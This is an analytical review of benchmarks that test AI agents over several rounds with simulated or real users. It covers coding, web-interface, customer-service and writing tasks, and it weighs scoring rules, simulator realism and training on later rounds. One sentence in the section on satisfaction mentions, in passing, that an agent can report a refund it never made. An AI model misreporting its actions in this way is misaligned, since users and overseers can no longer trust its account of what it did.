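The two strongest models lost about half their successes but kept first and second place. Most models used roughly three times as many steps. Sonnet lost little and rose from fifth place to third. But the 95% interval for its multi-round success is 13% to 26%, and Gemini's is 12% to 24%, so the new order of those two could easily be due to chance.

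This is compatible with UserSWE, because later rounds can help an agent that began with a vague request even if it still does worse than it would have with a complete one. The stopping rules also differ. In UserSWE, the program checks the tests after every round, and the user keeps pointing out failures until the tests pass or the budget runs out. In SWE-Interact, the user never sees the test results, and the agent submits its work once. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted after the first correction, before the user had mentioned everything.

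Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Another 12% marked necessary requirements that the simulated user had never passed on. No agent could have known about these requirements, so part of the measured loss comes from a fault in the test. The forgotten requirements fit earlier experiments by Laban and colleagues, in which models lost track of details scattered over a conversation.

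### A clearer user

An agent's score also depends on how well the user explains the problem. Wu and colleagues reran the 50 single-issue tasks with four agents and an ideal user who describes the symptom clearly and suggests the correct cause in every round. The table gives the length-discounted pass rates:

| Agent | Changing persona | Ideal user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.668 | 0.688 | +0.020 |
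| GPT-6-Astra | 0.580 | 0.656 | +0.076 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.562 | 0.628 | +0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | 0.428 | −0.042 |

Three of the four agents did better with the ideal user, and their ranking stayed the same. Opus's lead over GPT-6-Astra shrank from 0.088 to 0.032, so a benchmark with an ideal user would make the two look much closer. But users stayed clear and correct for five consecutive rounds on the same issue in only 0.72% of the recorded sessions, or 2.81% of those that lasted that long.

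The differences are small for a test of 50 tasks. Opus's gain amounts to one extra task solved in the first round, and Kimi's loss to about two, so Kimi may not really do worse with a clear user. The test also changes two things at once, because the ideal user both explains the symptom better and gives the agent a correct diagnosis. The diagnosis could be the more useful of the two.

Another comparison groups all 72 tasks by whether the opening request is clear or vague. Fable scored 0.656 on the clear ones and 0.388 on the vague ones, the widest gap of any agent. DeepSeek did slightly better after vague openings (0.604) than after clear ones (0.516), the opposite of its result with the ideal user. Only 17 tasks have vague openings, and they may have been easier for DeepSeek. The controlled test is more reliable because it uses the same tasks with both users, but it didn't include Fable,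 the agent that clarity may affect most.

The user's style accounts for only a small part of the losses in SWE-Interact. Its standard user is a terse senior developer who reveals requirements gradually and complains about details. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced this user with a neutral one who revealed more at once, four of the five models improved. Opus 4.8 rose from 22.7% to 29.3%, closing about a quarter of the gap to the 50.7% it reached with complete instructions.

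The model that plays the user can also affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by two tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user, but trailed it by five when GPT-5.5 itself played the user.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, offer independent evidence that the best agent depends on how people make their requests. They turned recorded coding sessions into simulations and ran five newer models on 58 of them. Their score multiplies the share of the user's goals that the agent met by

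(real user's follow-ups + 1) / (simulated user's follow-ups + 1).

If an agent meets 60% of the goals with four follow-ups and the real user sent five, it scores 0.6 × 6/5 = 0.72. With nine follow-ups, it would score 0.36.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but GPT-6 Sol led when the opening request was detailed and came third when it was brief. GPT-6 Sol also led on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on an event during the task, such as a failed test, and came fourth on the 23 tasks in which one did. When the opening request was detailed, all the models met similar numbers of goals and the GPT models needed fewer messages, but the Claude models met more goals when it was brief.

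A ranking based only on complete requests could therefore rank GPT-6 Sol too high for someone who decides what they want as they go. But each model ran only once on each task, each group has 23 to 35 tasks, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the ranks.

They also compared three benchmarks' rankings of the same five models with the ranking from Agent Arena, which is based on how agents do in real users' sessions. Their own benchmark agreed best with Agent Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.60 for SWE-Together, which also has a simulated user, and 0.53 for DeepSWE, which has no user. These results fit the idea that including a user brings a benchmark closer to people's experience, but with only five models, a change in the order of one pair accounts for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60.

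### Corrections in recorded sessions

*SWE-Together*, from Meta (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also counts the corrections that an agent needs. The team started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and kept the 109 that they could rebuild and mark reliably. Their simulated user follows the original user's requests but speaks only when the agent's progress requires it. Four annotators mistook its sessions for real ones 46% of the time, close to chance.

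Claude Opus 4.8 did best of seven models, with 63% of runs successful and 1.38 corrections per task. (A hint that something may be wrong counts as a fifth of a correction.) GPT-5.5 had a 58% success rate and 1.59 corrections per task, and MiniMax-2.7 came last with 40% and 2.17. Across the seven models, those with higher success rates tended to receive fewer corrections (correlation −0.92).

Wu and colleagues at Meta conclude that stronger models need less help from the user. That is probably true, but the two measures are closely linked because the same mistake can both make the simulated user object and cause the agent to fail the task. They would correlate strongly even if corrections never helped. The benchmark also has no single-round version, so we can't tell how much of the 63% depends on the user's messages.

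In this benchmark, a correction is a sign of a worse agent, whereas in UserSWE the later messages allow agents to succeed. An evaluation can report both how often an agent succeeds and how much correction it needs, as SWE-Together does, so that someone can choose between an agent that fixes slightly more bugs and one that needs less supervision.

Almost half of SWE-Together's tasks come from a collection of real sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages, about 13 per session. Developers contribute by installing a tool that logs their work with coding agents in public repositories.

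In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of messages by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. With interruptions included, the figure was 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of rounds.

Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because the category includes users who change their minds about what they want. The labels came from a language model, and its judgment of whether the user was pushing back matched people's in 79 of 100 test messages. Sessions with pushback can also succeed. Another model rated the success of 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100, so in many of them the user evidently objected and still got most of what they wanted.

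That success rate is probably too high. The tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code, so sessions in which the developer gives up and discards everything may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up a fifth of the total and each scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 59. The contributors are also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

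Debugging accounts for 12.1% of these users' messages, the same share as writing new code, while 18.2% ask the agent to explain existing code. UserSWE therefore covers a fairly narrow part of the work, where a test can show whether the agent has finished. Users objected most often in two groups of messages, each with a 74% objection rate. One group concerned a technical problem with version-control records and came mostly from the logging tool's own repository. The other concerned work on user interfaces, where the user may dislike how the page looks even if the code runs perfectly.

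## Building a web interface over five requests

People building a web page often want more once they see the first version, whereas people who report a bug are usually satisfied once it is fixed. The model also has to keep earlier features working as it handles each new request. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 such tasks, each with five requests. The first request is for a small web application, and the other four change or extend it. After the first round, the model always starts from its own latest code, so a fault from round two can still be there in round five.

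People wrote all the requests in advance. If a button doesn't work, the next message won't mention it.

### One task from the first request to the last

One task concerns prior authorisation, the approval that a pharmacy needs before an insurer will pay for certain drugs. The user wants a console for handling an appeal. In outline, the five requests are:

1. Build a console that shows the case, the possible actions and the blocked ones.
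2. Add a rehearsal that shows what an action would do without saving anything.
3. Let the user save a limited change, then show the record as it now stands.
4. Add a way to reverse a change.
5. Reconstruct the trail of evidence so that the user can close the case for audit.

The page has to read and write records in a simulated pharmacy system. Some of the functions it can call return the true state of the case. Others are decoys that return, for example, an old snapshot or a draft receipt. A page that displays "saved" based on a draft receipt would look finished but should fail.

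In each round, the model returns a message to the user and the complete code. A program builds the page and opens it in a browser, where a second model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, clicks through it as a user would. MiMo-V2.5 then grades the result from one to five on presentation (whether the page is readable and well organised), execution (whether the features requested in this round, and earlier ones still required, work) and alignment (whether the message matches what the page does). The round passes if all three scores are at least four. If the program can't build the page, the round fails, and so do any later rounds that depend on it.

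Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eight models, failed some rounds over a single fault. A roadmap for cutting carbon emissions contained all the requested information, but several labels on the chart's axis had run together into one unreadable string. A drone simulator let the user change the controller's settings, but every test flight gave the same result. A film festival schedule sent the wrong codes to the booking system, so every attempt to hold a slot failed. A real user would probably have noticed any of these faults and asked for a correction.

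### Most rounds pass, but most tasks contain a failure

Opus passed 74.9% of rounds but all five rounds in only 37.3% of tasks. The table's last column gives the percentage of tasks that would pass all five if success in one round were unrelated to success in another. Peng and colleagues calculated it by multiplying each model's pass rates for the five rounds.

| Model | Rounds passed | All five passed | Expected if independent |
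|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9 | 37.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.7 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.1 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.2 | 2.0 | under 0.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 21.1 | 1.3 | under 0.1 |
| Average | 42.7 | 11.8 | about 5 |

A rougher calculation for Opus, 0.749 to the fifth power, gives nearly the same answer, about 0.24. The actual 37.3% is well above that, so its successes cluster in some tasks and its failures in others. Opus failed about 188 of its 750 rounds, and these failures fell in 94 tasks, an average of two per task.

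Some tasks are harder than others. The benchmark has 50 tasks about presenting information, 50 about interactive tools and 50, like the pharmacy console, that depend on an outside system. Opus passed 82.4%, 81.2% and 61.2% of rounds in the three groups. Calculating separately for each group raises the expected figure only from 24% to 27%, so differences between the groups don't explain most of the clustering. The rest may come from differences in difficulty within each group and from faults in the code that cause several rounds in a row to fail. After a round that passed, Opus passed the next one 83.6% of the time. If its pass rate was about the same in every round, it passed only about half the time after a failure.

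Its pass rate can't have varied much, because the product of its five actual rates (23.4%) is so close to what five equal rates would give. Roughly three-quarters of its tasks therefore ended with a page that passed, about twice as many as passed in every round. For a user who cares only about the finished page, 37.3% understates its success. But 75% may overstate it, because the model that clicks through the page is told to concentrate on the current request and not to test everything, so it could easily miss an old feature that had stopped working.

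Across all eight models, pass rates were similar in the first two rounds, then fell to 39.4% in the third and 35.1% in the fourth. Part of this decline occurred because 11.5% of all rounds never ran after an earlier one had produced nothing usable. Peng and colleagues also examined 110 cases in which a model passed one round and failed the next. In 58, the model broke something that had worked before, and in the other 52, it kept the old features but didn't fulfill the new request.

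MiMo-V2.5 both operates the page and grades it, so if it misses a broken control while clicking, it may also miss the fault when grading. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 86.7% of 240 sampled rounds, and using GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.6-Plus for one or both jobs gave similar agreement. But in another sample, the grader failed 11.7% of the rounds that people had passed. A task must pass all five rounds, so if such errors were independent, a task with five good rounds would succeed only 54% of the time.

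An earlier web benchmark shows that spreading requests over several rounds can help as well as hurt. *FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared sending ten requests for a website one at a time with sending them all in one message. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.5% of the tests when it got all the requests at once and 45.5% when it got them one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with separate requests, rising from 57.2% to 75.0%. By the end, Claude had lost 22.8% of the features it had built correctly in earlier rounds, and Gemini had lost 4.5%. Perhaps building a site in stages is easier for a model that doesn't overwrite its earlier work. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

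### The same gap in software

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total, between five and 15 per task. In one task, described in the blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, the agent writes a tool that builds several pieces of software at once. The first request requires the tool to keep building the other pieces when one fails. The fifth request reverses this and requires the tool to start nothing new after a failure, with an option to restore the old behaviour. After each round, tests check everything that is still required, and the attempt ends the first time the agent fails them.

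Shen and colleagues scored each agent in two ways. For the single-round score, the agent gets correct code for all the earlier rounds and has one try at the next. For the multi-round score, it works from its own code, and a round counts if any of four attempts gets that far. Opus 4.7 had a single-round score of 76.7% and a multi-round score of 54.0%, and it completed 11 of the 26 tasks (42.3%) in at least one attempt. For 12 of the 13 agents, the single-round score was 22 to 40 points higher than the multi-round score. The agent with the best single-round score ranked third on the multi-round score.

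The gap therefore appears in software too, but the scoring rule could produce much of it. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing any round, regardless of who wrote the earlier code. Since one failure forfeits all the later rounds, it would average about 33% on a nine-round task in a single attempt, or 69% with the best of four independent attempts. Opus's 54.0% lies between the two, so the multi-round score alone can't show that agents do worse on their own code than on someone else's.

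The pass rate averaged over all agents falls from 46.7% in round one to 21.3% in round five, though a decline was almost inevitable under this rule. When at least one attempt passed the first round, at least one also passed the second 78% of the time. From the fourth round to the fifth, the figure was 93%. By then the weaker agents and the harder tasks had mostly dropped out, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the later rounds were easier.

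Shen and colleagues also found that agents solved 57% of the rounds they had previously failed when they started from correct code. This result is less informative than it seems, because agents starting from correct code solved 52–57% of all rounds from the third to the eighth.

The two benchmarks differ in how often agents break old features. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes such breakages as the bottleneck in EvoCode-Bench. Shen and colleagues, however, labelled between 87% and 90% of failed rounds as mainly failures to implement something required. Breakages were more common among the strongest agents, which lasted long enough to build working features that later changes could break.

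### Could a better first response make the rest unnecessary?

The later requests in these benchmarks were written in advance, so no first response could have prevented them. In real use, a good enough first response might leave the user with nothing more to ask for. To do that, the model would have to work out from the opening request what the user would otherwise ask for later.

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested something close to this. Kikuta took WildChat conversations in which a user had asked for a change to a piece of work, such as an email or a program, then gave each model the conversation before that request and asked it to predict the request. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the predictions, counting one as a match only if it covered everything the user had asked for. Its judgments agreed with a human annotator's on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

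The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, matched 28% of 1,136 requests with one guess and 47% with five. With five guesses, it matched 40–50% of the requests in each of the six most common kinds of work, which include code, documents, lists and emails. The estimated ceiling for these kinds was 57–65%.

The ceiling is the share of requests that at least one of the eight tested models matched. A better model might exceed it by matching requests that all eight missed. But it is a high target for any single model, because eight models with five guesses each make 40 guesses in total, and some will be right by luck. Kikuta leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the remaining 39% of requests.

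A first response also can't follow five guesses at once. One of Kikuta's baselines offers every user the same five requests, which include making the text shorter and adding more detail, and a single draft can't do both. The one-guess results are therefore more relevant to the objection. The best model scored 28%, with a ceiling of 40%. Even these figures may be too high, because the models could take it as given that the user was about to ask for a change, and their input often included earlier corrections from the same conversation.

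Some requests contain facts that the model had no way of knowing. One user had the assistant polish an email asking for a training session, then asked it to add that the session could take place in the team's regular Monday meeting, which the conversation had not mentioned before. With five guesses, gpt-6.1-sol matched only 18% of requests that brought in new information, compared with 57% of the rest. These rates imply that about a quarter of requests contained something new. Missing facts are only part of the difficulty, since the model also failed to match 43% of the requests that added no information.

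The objection is still partly right. Users also ask models to correct plain errors, and a model that makes fewer errors will receive fewer of these requests, whether or not it can predict them. The original replies came from ChatGPT models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may already avoid some of those errors.

### Asking questions before the first response

A model can ask users what they want instead of guessing. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Questions the Right Way*, built PAWNI, a system that questions the user about a task and then writes a detailed request for an ordinary chatbot. They tested it with four people who each had one large task, such as planning a 30-day trip around Europe or a 16-week course on quantum computing. On the first day, the participants used a chatbot as they usually would and needed 12, 1, 8 and 4 rounds. The next day they repeated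 the tasks with PAWNI, and all four were satisfied after one round with the chatbot.

But before that single round, they had answered between 30 and 46 questions over three to five rounds with PAWNI. If those earlier rounds are counted, the average falls only from 6.25 rounds to 4.75, and the person who had needed one round now needed six. The average time hardly changed, from 44.0 minutes without PAWNI to 46.5 with it. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to do the work of clarifying the task, but in a different form.

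With only four participants, the result is suggestive at most, and the order of the two days weakens it further. Practice on the first day seems at least as likely to have helped PAWNI as to have hurt it, though Sankar and colleagues argue that it put PAWNI at a disadvantage. Participants who work out what they want by reading drafts had read several the day before, so they could answer PAWNI's questions better. One participant's task also changed when PAWNI pointed out that the budget wouldn't cover two travellers and the participant cut the trip to one.

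A larger experiment shows another reason questions can reduce the number of rounds. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received it immediately. Everyone got one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the instructions. The lock, for instance, had to be installed within a week, and one of the questions was whether the participant wanted to install it personally. A faulty recommendation could match that preference and still miss the deadline.

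The people who answered questions wrote fewer follow-up requests and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault if a question had covered that part of the decision. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, and so less inclined to check the recommendations. A drop in follow-up requests can therefore mean that the first response was better, or that the user didn't notice what was wrong with it.

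## Simulated users and real people

Because the smart-lock experiment involved real people, it could show them accepting faulty recommendations. Most of the interactive tests described so far use simulated users, which are cheaper and make the tests easier to repeat. How much we can learn from such a test about people's experience depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real people.

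### A thousand sessions with people

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of models that used real people throughout. It introduced a framework called HALIE and collected 1,015 sessions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers chatted about social situations, answered quiz questions, solved crosswords, corrected summaries or wrote metaphors. Each session used either Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, or one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Of these versions, TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage had been trained to follow instructions, but Davinci had not.

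HALIE extends an ordinary benchmark by recording the whole session as well as the final output, collecting judgments from the user as well as outside raters, and measuring enjoyment and satisfaction as well as quality.

The quiz gives the most direct comparison between scores with and without interaction. Lee and colleagues gave each model the questions on its own, then had people answer them with the model's help, asking it whatever they liked. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models on its own but tied for first as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model on its own and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo. These differences may be partly due to people learning how to ask, since they included the answer options in their messages more often as the quiz went on, especially with TextBabbage.

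These reversals were in the minority, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Each subject had only six questions, so one question could move a model's own score by 17 points. The quiz also involved no refinement in the sense used here, because the program sent the model only the latest message, and the model couldn't see or revise what it had written before.

In the summary task, outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the source, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But the people who corrected the summaries changed TextBabbage's the most and found TextDavinci more helpful. TextBabbage had mostly copied long stretches of the document, which keeps a summary accurate but doesn't make it easy to edit into a good one.

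### Writing metaphors

In the creative task, 32 people worked in ten-minute sessions, each time writing as many sentences as they could to express a given metaphor. "Time is money", for example, might lead to "That flat tire cost me an hour." On request, the model offered five suggestions, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Seven other people rated the finished sentences.

| Model | Requests per sentence | Suggestions accepted | Writers' satisfaction (out of 5) | Outside raters' overall score |
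|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 0.92 | 51% | 4.42 | 78% |
| TextBabbage | 0.97 | 56% | 4.14 | 78% |
| Davinci | 0.77 | 71% | 4.33 | 88% |
| Jumbo | 1.03 | 68% | 4.40 | 84% |

Writers were most satisfied with what they wrote with TextDavinci, while raters preferred the sentences written with Davinci. However, neither the satisfaction scores nor the raters' scores differed significantly between models. Acceptance was significantly higher with Davinci than with TextDavinci. This suggests that writers found something usable more often with Davinci, which had no training in following instructions.

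The writers made about one request per sentence and did the rest by hand. The task is therefore closer to choosing from a list than to revising a speech over five rounds. Lee and colleagues also note that developers have since trained models for conversation, which may have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of score.

Studies like this are hard to repeat for every new model. Having each participant in the summary task try all four models would have taken about two hours instead of 30 minutes. Lee and colleagues see simulation as a promising way to save time, but insist that researchers test with people at least once to find out which automatic measures match the human results.

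### Where simulated customers go wrong

Two studies from 2026 did this for τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In one of its tasks, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Only the simulated user has these instructions. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received any information they asked for.

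In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for each of eight groups and 22 for a ninth, and each person did four tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five the agent succeeded when GPT-4o also simulated the user.

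By design, the agent's average success with the simulated user was 50%. With the US participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

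average error = sum over levels of (share of human sessions at that level) × |success with people − success with simulated user|.

For the US participants this came to 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user, because the simulated success rates come from the same five runs used to sort the tasks into levels. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and its success rate on that task would then look better with any later group of users. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole 31-point gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task would fail it five times in a row only 16% of the time. A second set of simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the error is due to chance.

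### Which users the simulation represents worst

Chance in those five runs can't explain differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. The US participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries:

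| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the dialect gap in the US was, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from a group of 22 people. A benchmark with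 one simulated user gives a single success rate, which cannot show this gap.

The simulated user was also more polite than real people, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its messages, about twice as often as they did. It asked questions about twice as often too. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite words sparingly, the average error fell by 4.9 points for the African American Vernacular English speakers and 6.2 for the Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for the Standard American English speakers. Giving it a typical name and home city also had mixed results, reducing the error for India and increasing it for Kenya.

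The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with the simulated user but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failed conversations with people, they blamed the user, who had, for example, misunderstood the task or followed only part of the instructions. Real customers probably make fewer such mistakes, because they know which keyboard they want without reading a page of instructions. The human results are a better guide to real use than the simulated ones, but the participants were still playing a role.

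### Thirty-one simulators compared with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison that used a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The comparison covered all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, with 451 participants from the United States and 31 models as simulated users. Three people did each task.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the sessions with humans. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. That rate is the most extreme of 31 results, so the typical error is smaller than 14 points. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters than it did with humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

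The simulators seem to have made the agent's job easier. Asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave both in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages and the person took eight. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation", and later repeated it. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a trip that the agent had just described as the wrong one. Averages over all the tasks show the same habits:

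| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined such measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates and one compares ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing one group of human participants with another gave 92.7.

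This index can make a simulator look worse or better than it is for a particular purpose. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure. So a simulator that doesn't write much like a customer can still give a fairly good estimate of how often the agent succeeds. GPT-5.1 had a higher overall index than GPT-4o, 73.5 to 71.2, but its success rates were off by 17.2 points. Someone who wants to know how often an agent succeeds should look only at the success-rate part of the index, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

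The real gap in success may be wider than the measured one, because the researchers used a language model to check whether participants had played their part properly and discarded the conversations that failed. This removes careless or dishonest workers, but also some of the confusion that a shop's customers would cause.

Prompting the model to act more realistically didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people on the same tasks. The model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

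### Satisfaction is harder to simulate than success

Participants also rated each session, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings were higher than theirs on nearly everything except whether the agent had completed the task. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher, more than half the length of the scale. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points out of five.

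The automatic database check was no substitute for asking participants either. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the sessions that failed the check, and unfinished or only partly finished in a third of those that passed. Some of these disagreements may be participants' mistakes, because an agent can report a refund it never made. Others may come from known faults in τ-bench. But participants' ratings of efficiency and of the overall conversation were also nearly the same whether the session passed or failed, so success on a test like this doesn't show that the user was satisfied.

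### Training a model on later rounds

Developers can also use simulated users in training. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for replies that people prefer when they compare single replies. A clarifying question rarely does well in such a comparison, because the benefit comes only after the user has answered it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded replies for what they led to later in the conversation. The procedure estimates the value of one reply as follows:

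1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a goal that the model can't see, continues the conversation with the model for up to two more rounds. The program does this three times, since the conversation could develop in different ways.
3. The program scores each continuation as a whole. The score is the quality of the result, minus a penalty for length, plus a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged with the user.
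4. The average of the three scores is the reward for the original reply.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write replies with high rewards and less likely to write those with low ones.

In symbols, the reward is the average over continuations of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score.

For documents λ is 0.0001, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2 points.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never asked for. The trained model first asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors. Both replies score zero when judged only on whether they contain a correct program. When the reward also counts the next two rounds, the question scores much higher because it leads to a program that passes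 every test.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users for one of the four trained versions:

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
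| Code: programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document: engagement rating | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The documents improved the least. Training added 1.8 points to the similarity score beyond what the prompt achieved, and another trained version added 3.5. Engagement changed much more, but the training had rewarded it directly, so this mostly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

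The similarity score is also an odd measure of writing. The simulated user's goal was an existing article from the website Medium. The score measures how many words and phrases the final document shares with that article, so a better article in different words would score poorly.

### The same model with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then tested the three assistants with 201 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants noted some ideas of their own, then exchanged at least eight messages with one of the assistants without knowing which. They rated the conversation every three rounds and the document at the end.

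Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document nine or ten out of ten, compared with 39.3% for the original model. They also finished 10.4% faster. Ratings of the conversation fell between the sixth and ninth rounds with the original model but kept rising with the trained one. One participant liked being made to think of "things you never thought of", but another complained of having to repeat information.

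The benefit seen in simulation also appeared with real people, but its size is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0 to 35 percentage points. The 17.6% rise in satisfaction that Wu and colleagues report appears to be this difference in percentage points. The results for the prompted model are another reason not to rely on simulation alone. It used fewer tokens than the original model in the simulated document task, but people took longer with it than with the other two models, and one person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

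The study gives no separate results for creative writing, and only the writers judged the documents. Someone who has spent half an hour answering an assistant's thoughtful questions may like the resulting story more for that reason. That would still be satisfaction, but a reader might not share it.

### What a simulated user can stand in for

A simulated user is most useful when researchers want to hold the user's behaviour steady or change one part of it. They can return to the same point in a conversation, try a different reply from the model and see what follows. The blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that records of real conversations don't allow this, because nobody knows how the user would have answered if the model had asked a question instead. Researchers can also specify the user's behaviour in advance, as Wu and colleagues did with the personas in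 UserSWE.

The result then applies to users who behave that way. It is not yet known whether it also ranks agents correctly for people, because both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with human users. If simulated users add ten points to every agent's score, the ranking does not change. But an agent that rarely asks for missing details would gain more than others from a user who volunteers them. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

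Creative work is harder to check this way. The simulated writer in CollabLLM could end the conversation when the draft was close enough to its target article. A person writing a fairy tale has no such target, and may decide what the story is about only after rejecting two drafts. A simulated user can test whether a model keeps a story about a boat in a wedding speech while cutting the speech to four minutes, but only the speaker can say whether they are happy to read it out.
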